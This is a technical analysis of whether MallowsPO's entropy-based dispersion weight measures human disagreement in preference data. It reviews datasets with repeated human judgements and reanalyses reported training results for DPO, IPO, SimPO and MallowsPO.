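A simpler explanation for the difference between the datasets is the variety of tasks in each. Every IMDB prompt asks for the same kind of text, so the model's uncertainty should vary little between prompts. Conversations with an assistant range from one-word factual answers to life advice, so the model's uncertainty should vary more. Human agreement may well vary with the task too, but the two histograms contain only model entropies and can't confirm this.

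Even the narrow IMDB range may reflect sizeable differences in entropy, because the formula takes a logarithm. If $-\log(H/\log n)$ averages 1.5 before scaling, a prompt with a weight of 0.8 has about 1.8 times the normalised entropy of a prompt with a weight of 1.2.

### Prompts at the two ends

The individual prompts are more persuasive than the histograms. In Anthropic HH, the low-dispersion prompts include questions about the capital of Kentucky and whether the Battle of Waterloo was in Belgium. The high-dispersion prompts include requests for help getting over a fear, ways to reuse old magazines, and advice on helping a friend with imposter syndrome. Most readers would probably sort these prompts the same way.

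One of the high-dispersion prompts asks for three bullet points on how to teach a child to set the dinner table. Table layout is conventional and the user has fixed the format, but three short pieces of advice can be worded in many ways, and that alone would raise the entropy. The prompt could still belong in the high-dispersion group if people found any sensible list as good as another. But if one list put the fork on the wrong side, people would agree about which was better, and the estimate might hardly change.

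The opposite problem appears in a low-dispersion conversation about NASA. The assistant has wrongly told the user that NASA has no missions under way, and the user's last message is "Thank you for this information." A model can easily predict the reply, since "You're welcome" is a stock phrase, but that doesn't show that people agree it's the best one. Some people may not care which polite reply they get, which counts as high dispersion under the Mallows model, and others may prefer a reply that corrects the mistake.

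The lists in the appendix show another pattern, which may have nothing to do with how much people disagree. All four low-dispersion examples are follow-ups in a longer conversation, whereas five of the seven high-dispersion examples are opening messages. Earlier turns give a model more context, which tends to make its next words easier to predict. Eleven examples chosen by the authors are too few to establish this, but comparing estimates for first and later messages would be easy.

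### Wording outweighs the choice of answer

The examples suggest that most of the entropy in an answer generally comes from how to phrase it. Suppose a model answers the question about the best US city in 100 tokens. At one token, it gives four cities equal probability, which contributes 1.39 to the sum. The other 99 tokens contribute 1 each, for a total of 100.4. If the model gave all its probability to one city, the total would be 99. Before scaling, this difference changes the estimate by only 0.014, even though uncertainty about the city is the part that might reflect disagreement among people.

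As printed, the formula leaves out the model's uncertainty about the first token of the answer. Its first term is the uncertainty about the second token, given the first. If the model might answer "New York" or "Chicago", the formula misses the choice between them. For "New York", it counts only the uncertainty about what follows "New", which is small because "York" is so likely. If both answers were single tokens, such as "2" and "3", the sum would be empty and the estimate infinite. Including the model's prediction from the prompt alone would fix both problems.

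### The two answers affect the result

The estimate depends on the two answers in the pair, so a different pair for the same prompt would usually give a different weight, even though dispersion is supposed to be a property of the prompt. In the three-prompt dataset above, the weight is 1.29 if both answers have a normalised entropy of 0.2. Replacing one with an answer at 0.4 raises the average to 0.3 and lowers the weight to 0.97 (with $\phi^*$ unchanged). Winata et al. and Zhao et al. both describe the quantity as the predictive entropy of the preference pair, which is more accurate than calling it a property of the prompt.

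This can lower the weight of an easy comparison. If the rejected answer wanders from topic to topic, the next words will often be hard for the model to predict, so the entropy goes up. The formula then gives a higher estimate of disagreement, even though nearly everyone would prefer the other answer.

The estimate doesn't depend on which answer won, because the formula adds the two entropies either way. Reversing every label in the dataset wouldn't change any of the weights. Nor would replacing the labellers with people from another country or giving them different instructions, as long as the prompts and answers stayed the same. But changing the labellers or their instructions could change the actual dispersion a great deal.

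The sum approximates the entropy of the model's whole answer only if the two answers are typical of what the model would write. The Llama3 experiments come closer to meeting this condition because the model wrote its own answers, although each pair consists of the best and worst of five. For Anthropic HH, other systems wrote the answers, so the sum measures a model's uncertainty as it reads text it might never have produced.

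### Answers of different lengths

Both sums in the formula run to $N-1$, where $N$ is the length of the longer answer. The formula doesn't define tokens past the end of the shorter answer, so the result depends on how a programmer fills those positions.

The simplest choice is to let the empty positions after the shorter answer ends add nothing. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens, the other has 20, and both have an average normalised entropy of 0.3 per token. The longer answer contributes 0.3 to the average, but the shorter one contributes only 0.06, because its total entropy is divided by 100 instead of 20. The result is 0.18 instead of 0.3. In the three-prompt dataset, with $\phi^*$ unchanged, the weight would rise from 0.97 to 1.38, and a difference in length would be mistaken for agreement among people.

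If the program instead kept recording the model's predictions over the padding (filler tokens that make sequences in a batch equally long), the sum would include entropies unrelated to either answer. Dividing each answer's entropy by its own length before averaging would avoid both problems and give 0.3 in this example, whatever the two lengths were.

### When the model doesn't know

High entropy can also come from ignorance. The capital of Kentucky is Frankfort, but Louisville is bigger and better known, so a weak model might split its probability between them. People who looked it up would still agree on the answer. The weight for this prompt would be too low, so training would at first do less to teach the model a fact it needs to learn.

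A model may also be confident where people are divided, for example because its training text mentions New York far more often than other cities. The entropy would then be low and the weight high.

These errors depend on the model, so a prompt's weight can change with the reference model. A larger model that knows more state capitals will assign lower dispersion to questions about them. If the weight measured only people's disagreement, it would be the same for every model.

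### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty over the meanings of its answers rather than their wording. A researcher samples several complete answers from the model, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy across the groups. Researchers usually use the method to detect when a model may be making up an answer.

Suppose a model answers "1 + 1 = ?" with "2" 40% of the time, "The answer is 2" 35% of the time and "It's 2" 25% of the time. The entropy over these three wordings is 1.08. The model answers the city question with "New York" half the time and "Chicago" the other half, so the entropy is 0.69. Judged by wording, the arithmetic prompt looks more dispersed. But the three arithmetic answers mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is 0, while the city answers still have an entropy of 0.69. Semantic entropy therefore ranks the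 city question as more dispersed, as a person would expect.

Semantic entropy also depends less on the preference pair, because the researcher samples fresh answers from the prompt. But it takes more work, because the model has to write several answers to every prompt and a person or another model has to decide which ones match. It works best for short answers with a clear meaning. Long answers about how to become a famous writer will rarely mean exactly the same thing, so nearly every sample would form its own group, and the entropy would depend mostly on the number of samples.

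Semantic entropy is a better measure of a model's uncertainty about what to answer, but we still need evidence that it reflects differences in people's preferences. It can be high because the model lacks knowledge. A model that is unsure whether Kentucky's capital is Frankfort or Louisville is choosing between answers with different meanings, not just different wording. Semantic entropy also would not reveal disagreement among people if the model always recommended New York.

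### How earlier training changes the estimate

Preference training itself changes a model's entropy. The early paper gives a small artificial example with five options ("arms") whose rewards are random. In each comparison, the arm with the higher reward on that draw wins. Under the published reward probabilities, any two of the first three arms beat each other half the time, so there is no majority preference among them.

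Chen and colleagues drew 16 comparisons and trained on them with several values of β. When β was small, DPO tended to put all its probability on the arm that looked best in those comparisons. An entropy estimate from such a model would be badly wrong. If one arm had 99% of the probability and the others shared the rest equally, $-\log(H/\log n)$ would be 3.1. With $\phi^*$ equal to 1, this would imply φ of about 0.04, or near-total agreement, even though the top three arms were evenly matched. The low entropy would come from the small training sample.

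Evidence from language models is less simple. The authors cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) for the observation that a higher β reduces the variety of answers to a single prompt under both RLHF and DPO. This is surprising because β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a stronger penalty would normally help preserve variety. A developer therefore can't assume that a high β will leave the entropies unchanged.

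The usual procedure takes its estimates from the reference model, so they don't change during a training run. They can still depend on how the reference model was trained. For example, Meta had already used DPO to train the Llama3 models, so an estimate from Llama3-8B-Instruct partly reflects Meta's preference data and training settings. A pretrained model would avoid this but may be worse at predicting assistant-style answers.

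Training in several rounds could create a feedback loop if the developer took new estimates from the latest model each time. In the earlier New York and Chicago example, full training with MallowsPO-θ took the model from an even split to 88% for New York. The entropy over the two answers would fall from 0.69 to 0.37, and the prompt would count as less contested in the next round, even though people were still split 51–49.

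## What repeated human judgements show

The direct evidence on dispersion comes from datasets in which several people judge the same pair of completions. A researcher can then count how many prefer each one instead of inferring disagreement from a model's uncertainty. A few judges per pair are enough to estimate how much people disagree on average, but finding out which prompts they disagree about takes many more.

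### How many judges are enough

Suppose 70% of people would choose completion A over completion B. With four judges, the standard error of the estimated share is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 4}$, or 23 percentage points. With 25 judges it is 9 points.

| True majority for A: 70% | 4 judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 23 points | 9 points |
| Chance that all judges agree | 25% | below 0.1% |
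| Chance of a tie | 26% | none |
| Chance that most judges choose B | 8% | 2% |
| A typical result | 3 of 4 for A | 18 of 25 for A |
| 95% interval after that result | 19% to 99% | 51% to 88% |

If A and B are neighbours in the central ranking, the logistic formula converts a 70% majority for A into a dispersion weight of 0.85. With 18 of 25 votes for A, the plausible weights range from about 0.02 to 2.0. With three of four votes for A, the plausible weights extend above 5, and B may even be the more popular answer. For a 70% majority, reducing the standard error of A's vote share to five percentage points would take 84 judges.

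Average disagreement across a whole dataset is much easier to estimate than disagreement on a single pair. If two judges rated each of 10,000 pairs, we could estimate the rate at which two people disagree to within about one percentage point. But small panels exaggerate the differences between pairs. If people split 70–30 on every pair, four judges would all agree on about a quarter of the pairs and tie on another quarter, so the dataset would seem to mix easy prompts with contested ones.

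### Two datasets with individual labels

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The datasets' creators had previously released only labels combined across annotators, and helped the researchers publish the individual labels.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Judges per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
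| Annotators in total | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Task | choose between two responses, or call a tie | score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Weighted κ | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences both ways | 11% | 15% |

Weighted κ measures agreement between judges. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A pair of responses counts as diverging if the judges preferred different responses, unless every judge either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each judge's preference from that judge's scores for the two responses, treating a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant.

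Both κ values are low, so disagreement is common in ordinary preference data. The two percentages of diverging pairs are harder to compare, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. If 90% of people prefer the same answer in a pair, at least one judge will dissent in 27% of three-judge panels, 34% of four-judge panels, 41% of five-judge panels and 93% of 25-judge panels.

Measured disagreement also depends on how people record their preferences. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators both compared items in pairs and scored them from 1 to 5. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with paired comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one annotator's ratings and 81% of another's. In HelpSteer2, an annotator who favoured extreme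 scores would register many more "significant" preferences than one who stayed near the middle of the scale. This may partly explain why HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref but more with strong preferences on both sides.

### The contested items missing from public data

Zhang and colleagues note that the original public release of HelpSteer2, about 10,000 samples, excludes those with high disagreement, so it lacks many of the items a study of dispersion would need. Removing them makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, and it gives a reward model cleaner labels, but it also makes people appear to agree more than they do.

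Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a 90% majority and half have a 60% majority, and three judges label each pair. Two people chosen at random would disagree 33% of the time. Keeping only the pairs on which all three judges agreed would remove 27% of the pairs with a 90% majority and 72% of those with a 60% majority. The remaining labels would contain no disagreement, but new judges would still disagree with each other 26% of the time. HelpSteer2's filter was less strict, but any filter of this kind removes contested pairs and makes agreement on the remaining ones look higher than it is.

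Filtering would also change the weights in MallowsPO, since each prompt's weight depends on the rest of the dataset. In the earlier three-prompt example, removing the most contested prompt would lower the middle prompt's weight from 0.97 to 0.86.

### Why the judges disagreed

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new pairs per dataset to check whether they could apply the categories consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with an unweighted κ of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

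The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes. The last column shows whether each cause comes from the prompt or from the two responses, judging by the paper's definitions and examples. This column isn't part of the published taxonomy.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Comes mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | the prompt |
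| Length | 38% | 44% | the pair |
| Format | 20% | 32% | the pair |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | both |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | both |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | both |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% | both |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | both |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | the pair |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | the pair |

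Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disputes over safety refusals appear in MultiPref and not in HelpSteer2. A different mix of prompts would change the table. The samples are also small, so a figure such as 38% could easily be off by ten points.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their examples make this plausible. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and sensible people could prefer either answer.

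But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and a pair alone doesn't show why its judges disagreed. If one judge had clicked at random on the necklace question, the answers would still differ in length, and a researcher could take that as the cause. The analysis also covers only pairs on which the judges disagreed. Many pairs on which they agreed presumably differ in length too, and without knowing how many, we can't say how much length contributed. Repeat judgements from the same people would also help here.

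### Causes in the prompt and causes in the pair

A dispersion index can describe only the disagreement that the prompt itself causes. The clearest such cause is an underspecified task. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response describes the server in the first person, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. The instruction permits both readings, so other responses to it would probably divide people too.

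Disagreement over length or format, by contrast, depends on the responses being compared. If a developer shortened the 356-word answer about necklaces to 53 words, any disagreement over length would disappear even though the prompt stayed the same. One pair in HelpSteer2 answers a question about two styles of Chinese hot pot, once with numbered points and once under headings. Some judges may prefer the headings, but they wouldn't have to choose between formats if both responses used headings.

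Many causes of disagreement depend on both the prompt and the responses. People's tastes may differ on a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, but they would have little to disagree about if the two poems were very similar. A question about overthrowing a government in a video game leads to disagreement over refusals only if one of the models refuses. People would also disagree less about the PostgreSQL prompt if both responses had followed the same interpretation of it.

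Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and format is the second most common in HelpSteer2. Both can vary between responses to the same prompt, which is a problem for a measure that assigns one number to each prompt. The prompt has a little influence on them, since a question about a capital city leaves less room for a 356-word answer than a question about gifts. But a developer who generated a new pair of responses would often get a different level of agreement.

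### How much one number can capture

Even if the Mallows model were exactly right, agreement about a pair would depend on the distance between its completions in the central ranking as well as on φ(x). For example, if one prompt has φ = 0.5, another has φ = 0.9, and each has three pairs whose completions are one, two and ten steps apart, the logistic formula gives average majorities of 91% for the first prompt and 68% for the second. The second prompt's majorities range from 55% to 89%. The difference between the two prompts accounts for 48% of the variance among the six majorities, and differences between pairs within a prompt account for the rest. In MallowsPO, the scaled reward, which is learned from the labels, has to account for those differences within a prompt. But real pairs also differ in length, format and tone, and people who disagree about those may not share a central ranking.

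To measure the split in real data, a researcher needs several pairs for each prompt and many judges for each pair. Four judges would be too few, because in the example the random variation from panels of four would be larger than the true variation between the six pairs. With 25 judges it would be about a fifth as large.

Infinity-Chat is suitable for measuring disagreement because it includes repeated human judgements of the same responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built this collection of 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. For 50 of the prompts, they collected 25 judgements on each of ten response pairs per prompt (12,500 in total) and 25 quality ratings for each of 15 responses per prompt (18,750 in total).

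Each prompt has ten pairs and 250 judgements, so the labels could be used to compare how much agreement varies between prompts with how much it varies between pairs from the same prompt. The distributions in the paper's main text don't show this because they treat every pair separately. If most of the variation were within prompts, no prompt-level index could predict agreement well, however accurately it was estimated.

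### Agreement on open-ended prompts

Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by the Shannon entropy of the 25 labels for each pair. The entropies tend to be high, and for some pairs the judges' choices were split almost evenly among all the labels. This is good evidence that people often disagree about open-ended requests. It doesn't show how much more they disagree about these than about factual questions, because the researchers chose prompts without a single right answer.

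The entropies also overstate disagreement about which response is better, because they count strong and weak preferences for the same response as different judgements. If all 25 judges preferred the first response, 13 strongly and 12 weakly, the entropy would be 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if 13 strongly preferred the first response and 12 strongly preferred the second.

For some analyses, the paper uses a second measure:

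$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of judges who preferred each response, and $C_{\text{tie}}$ is the number who called a tie. The measure doesn't depend on how strongly judges prefer a response, so it is 0 whenever they all favour the same one. But it is 0.5 if all 25 judges call a tie and 0.48 if they split 13 to 12, so it hardly distinguishes shared indifference from firm disagreement. Infinity-Chat records ties, so the underlying labels do distinguish these cases.

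In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators each assigned every item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. From these figures, two annotators would pick the same label about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose at random. The paper presents this as a high level of consistency, but the 43% of the time when they would differ matters just as much for a study of dispersion. Some of that disagreement is only about whether to call a tie.

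In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), groups of three judges compared user interfaces that different methods had generated for the same request. They agreed with a Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two judges) of 0.525. If one method was clearly better, judges would have found the choice easy even when the request was open to many designs, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that people agree more about interfaces than about text. In any study, agreement depends on both how contested the prompts were and how far apart the answers were.

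*Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) is a small study, but its complete rankings allow an estimate of φ itself. Three annotators each ranked three explanations in 104 tasks. The paper reports agreement of 0.42 between two of them and 0.167 among all three. If the second figure is an average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, a Mallows model with φ of about 0.5 would produce it.

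That estimate may reflect one unusual annotator, though. If one pair of annotators scored 0.42 and the average over the three pairs was 0.167, the other two pairs must have averaged only 0.04, so the third annotator's rankings barely agreed with the others'. That annotator may have wanted something different from an explanation, or may not have been paying attention. Fitting one φ to all three would treat that person's behaviour as a property of the material.

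Simulated judges are cheaper than people but can't replace them here. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to choose between responses on behalf of 50 famous people who differ on subjects such as diet and politics. GPT-4 also helped choose the people and wrote questions intended to divide them. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time. If the other 22% were independent mistakes, two famous people with identical tastes would still appear to disagree on 34% of questions. The dataset is useful for testing personalisation methods, but its level of disagreement is weak evidence of how often real people differ.

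### Whether reward models notice disagreement

A developer with only one label per pair would like a model to predict which pairs people disagree about. To test whether this is possible, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, where they knew how the judges had split.

Some of the models were ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. The researchers trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on each judge's individual label. The second version has the information needed to learn small reward gaps for contested pairs.

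The test score was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher disagreement score to a randomly chosen diverging pair than to a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. For a Bradley-Terry model, a smaller reward gap counted as predicting more disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
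| Bell-curve rewards, earlier method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Bell-curve rewards, new method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | not applicable | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they had every label. Two larger reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. A reward model's confidence was therefore not useful for detecting disagreement between people. This may be because contested pairs often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and the models learned to reward those features heavily.

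This result gives some practical support to the complaint against Bradley-Terry. Its rewards can represent a near-even split, but these models did not reliably learn to do so. MallowsPO-θ can represent only the same patterns of choice as Bradley-Terry, so switching to it wouldn't alone solve the problem.

The other three models predict a range of rewards for each response. The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, learns only from which response each judge preferred. The new method also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference, and it allows for judges giving similar scores to similar responses. On MultiPref, the new method chose the response that judges preferred 66% of the time, compared with 53% for the earlier method. The majority-label Bradley-Terry model also scored 66%, so detecting disagreement did not reduce the new method's accuracy.

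Small panels limit how high any model can score, so scores around 0.6 may be closer to the achievable maximum than they seem. Suppose people split evenly on half the pairs and 90% to 10% on the other half, and a pair counts as diverging if any of its four judges dissents. A model that knew every true split would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.78. The actual test used a stricter definition of diverging, so 0.78 is not its exact ceiling.

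They also had the advantage of training on several human labels per pair, which MallowsPO's estimate lacks. Their results show that disagreement is partly predictable from the text of a prompt and its responses, but not that the next-token probabilities of a model trained without those labels would contain the same information.

### Whether model judges notice it

Developers increasingly ask a language model to decide which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues checked how often such a judge declared a winner instead of a tie, using a prompt from a popular benchmark:

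| Human judges | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the model judge picked a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked one somewhat less often when people disagreed, but that difference disappeared when their preferences were strong. Picking a winner is not necessarily a mistake, since a 60–40 split still has a majority choice, but the model's verdicts alone give little idea that people disagreed.

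In MultiPref, when human judges disagreed over whether a model should refuse a request, the model judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, it tended to choose one that recommended professional help over one that only said it couldn't comply.

The researchers then used their best disagreement detector to score whole prompts. They took responses from five leading models to each prompt in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They multiplied each response's predicted chance of scoring 1 by its predicted chance of scoring 5, then averaged the five products. This comes close to a prompt-level dispersion measure learned from human disagreement, and averaging should reduce the influence of any one unusual response.

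The researchers read the 50 highest-scoring prompts and found that 42% involved a dispute over whether to comply and another 16% were underspecified. Many of the high-scoring prompts therefore seem likely to divide people, but the researchers did not collect repeated human judgements for them, so nobody knows how many actually do.

### Testing the entropy estimate

The Infinity-Chat study compares model scores with people's average preferences rather than predicting disagreement. Jiang and colleagues scored the responses using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is under a language model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between these scores and people's average preferences was 0.43 over all 500 pairs, but 0.25 among the 60% of pairs with the most disagreement. The researchers found a similar drop for most of the models they tested.

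Part of that drop would occur even with a perfect model. The averages for contested pairs are all close to an even split, so there is less true variation to predict and the random variation from 25 judges matters more. Whatever its cause, a lower correlation with the average doesn't show whether the model would have been uncertain about those pairs.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that it would. Jiang and colleagues generated 50 responses to each open-ended prompt from each of many models, and responses from the same model were often very similar. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how the paper measured and described this similarity, but also reports that 80.5% of 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river. Such uniform answers, like those of a model that always recommends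 New York, don't show whether readers agree that the answer is the best one.

None of these studies compares the neg-log dispersion estimate with repeated human labels. The closest evidence is the AUROC test of reward models, whose confidence is a different quantity from next-token entropy. Chen and colleagues leave a more accurate approximation of the index to future work.

A researcher could run the missing test fairly easily by computing the estimate for each Infinity-Chat pair from a reference model and correlating it with how often two of the 25 judges disagree. Repeating the calculation with per-prompt averages would show whether the estimate works better for prompts than for pairs. Comparing pairs of similar length would show whether it merely detects long answers.

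The measured correlation between a predictor and disagreement would depend heavily on the number of judges. If half the pairs had an even split and half had a 90% majority, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.91 with the observed disagreement among 25 judges, but only 0.57 with that among four. Using few prompts would also make the estimate imprecise. With 50 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. The researcher would also need to collect similar labels for factual questions, because Infinity-Chat's labelled prompts are all open-ended.

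## What training experiments show

Using the neg-log dispersion estimate as a weight could produce a better model even if the estimate measures human disagreement badly. Chen and colleagues tested this in four experiments, beginning with an artificial problem and ending with Llama3-8B-Instruct. In each, they compared models trained with DPO and with MallowsPO.

### An artificial problem with one prompt

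The first experiment uses the five arms with random rewards described earlier, with 16 comparisons as training data. There is no prompt, so dispersion cannot vary. φ is fixed at 0.05, and the paper describes the problem as a test of MallowsPO-φ without prompt dispersion.

With a single fixed φ, MallowsPO-θ would be DPO with a different β. MallowsPO-φ replaces the logistic curve with the Kendall curve, so this experiment tests whether the Kendall curve's shape helps.

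Chen and colleagues trained with a range of β values and compared the average reward with the KL divergence from the reference model. MallowsPO-φ reached a higher reward than DPO at the same divergence, especially when β was small. Its best reward over all values of β was also higher than DPO's. At small β, it kept some probability on several good arms, while DPO tended to put all of it on one.

The published comparisons show why DPO fails. Arm 5 loses nine of the 16, which leaves seven comparisons among the other four arms. Arm 1 has the best record, with five wins and one loss, although arms 2 and 3 have a higher average reward (16.5 against 15.5). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results puts arm 1 only 0.91 above arms 2 and 3, but DPO divides that gap by β. If the reference model gives every arm the same probability, fully trained DPO chooses arm 1 about half the time at β = 1 and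 more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

MallowsPO-φ avoided this even though its dispersion index was badly wrong. Under Kendall's distance, φ = 0.05 means that 95% of people would order two neighbouring arms as the central ranking does, but each of the top three arms beats the others half the time. The experiment, a single sample of 16 comparisons, is therefore some evidence for the Kendall curve but none that measuring dispersion helps.

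### Film reviews

In the second experiment, GPT-2-large, a small language model, learned to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. MallowsPO-θ performed about as well as DPO. The MallowsPO paper attributes this to low dispersion in the task.

A simpler reason is that almost all the IMDB weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2, close enough to 1 that the two losses are nearly the same. We should expect similar results whether or not people agree about film reviews.

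MallowsPO-φ reached the same accuracy as both with less drift from the reference model. If the two versions of MallowsPO used the same dispersion estimates, the difference in their results must again come from the shape of the curve.

### Dialogue with a small model

In the third experiment, the authors trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the human choices in Anthropic HH, using each method at two values of β. GPT-4 then compared each MallowsPO answer with the DPO answer to the same prompt, once in each order, and a tie counted as half a win.

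The test prompts came from Anthropic HH and from two datasets the models had not trained on. One of these, H4 Stack Exchange Preferences, contains mostly technical questions. The other, Stanford Human Preferences, covers 18 subject areas from cooking to legal advice. The table gives the win rates against DPO:

| Test prompts | β | MallowsPO-θ | MallowsPO-φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 0.1 | 57.67% | 53.33% |
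| Anthropic HH | 0.5 | 50.67% | 54.33% |
| H4 Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.36% | 55.78% |
| H4 Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.03% | 61.07% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.33% | 54.33% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.00% | 56.67% |

All twelve figures are above 50%, which is encouraging, but they are not independent tests, because the six figures at each β share the same DPO model.

The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts, but the percentages suggest about 150 or 300 per dataset. With 150, the standard error of each win rate would be about four percentage points, and only one of the twelve, 61.07%, would be more than two standard errors above an even split. With 300, four would be more than two standard errors above it.

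Chen and colleagues conclude that MallowsPO has a larger advantage on unfamiliar prompts. Its average win rate is 54.0% on Anthropic HH and 55.8% on the other two datasets, but this difference is small compared with the sampling error. MallowsPO-θ at β = 0.1 even has its highest win rate on Anthropic HH.

The size of the advantage also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, MallowsPO-θ won 57.67% of the Anthropic HH comparisons with DPO at β = 0.1. It won about 70% over five runs when the judge was ArmoRM, a reward model.

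The sample answers in the appendix suggest what kind of improvement GPT-4 rewarded. One prompt lists a woman's interests as bingo, knitting, shopping, her grandchildren and coffee. The DPO model suggests a hand-knitted sweater, then repeatedly suggests putting a Bible verse on it. The MallowsPO-θ model suggests a sweater, a coffee mug, knitting patterns and a tea cosy. Most people would probably prefer the second answer because it is more coherent, so the improvement here is in a basic quality that people agree on. These examples may not be typical, because the authors chose them and GPT-4 preferred the MallowsPO answer in each one.

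The paper gives only an overall win rate for each dataset. Separate win rates for low-dispersion and high-dispersion prompts would be more informative, because the advantage should change with a prompt's dispersion if the weights work as the theory suggests.

### Llama3 and the length-controlled win rate

The largest experiment started from Llama3-8B-Instruct and used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. A GPT-4 judge compares each of the tested model's answers with one written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. According to Zhao and colleagues, the judge's verdicts match those of human evaluators 68.5% of the time.

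Model judges tend to favour long answers. Zhao and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length.

Chen and colleagues added the dispersion weight to DPO and to two related methods. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls the gap between the two completions towards a fixed target. SimPO drops the reference model and divides the logarithm of each completion's probability by its length. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with the reported deviations in brackets:

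| Method | Without the weight | With the weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.55% (0.79) | 43.10% (0.77) | 0.55 |
| IPO | 43.38% (0.84) | 44.73% (0.87) | 1.35 |
| SimPO | 50.04% (0.77) | 51.89% (0.81) | 1.85 |

The ordinary win rates also rose, by 1.00, 1.35 and 1.65 percentage points. Their reported deviations are about 1.5 points, roughly what a sample of 805 questions would produce, so the deviations seem to include uncertainty from the choice of questions but not variation between training runs.

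If the errors in the two columns were independent, each gain would have a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 points, and none of the three would reach two standard errors. The real uncertainty could be smaller, because the models answered the same questions and some of the error would cancel. The paper doesn't report the question-by-question comparison needed to settle this.

The authors also repeated the DPO comparison with ten random seeds. MallowsPO had a higher average, a better top run and a smaller variance, so its gain over DPO, the smallest of the three, is less likely to be an accident of one training run. They don't report the same check for IPO or SimPO.

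They then compared DPO with MallowsPO-θ at three values of β and two learning rates, which set the size of each training step:

| β | Learning rate | DPO | MallowsPO-θ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 37.14% | 37.37% | +0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 40.08% | 41.08% | +1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 27.42% | 29.65% | +2.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 36.09% | 37.66% | +1.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 40.56% | 39.75% | −0.81 |
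| 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 42.55% | 43.10% | +0.55 |

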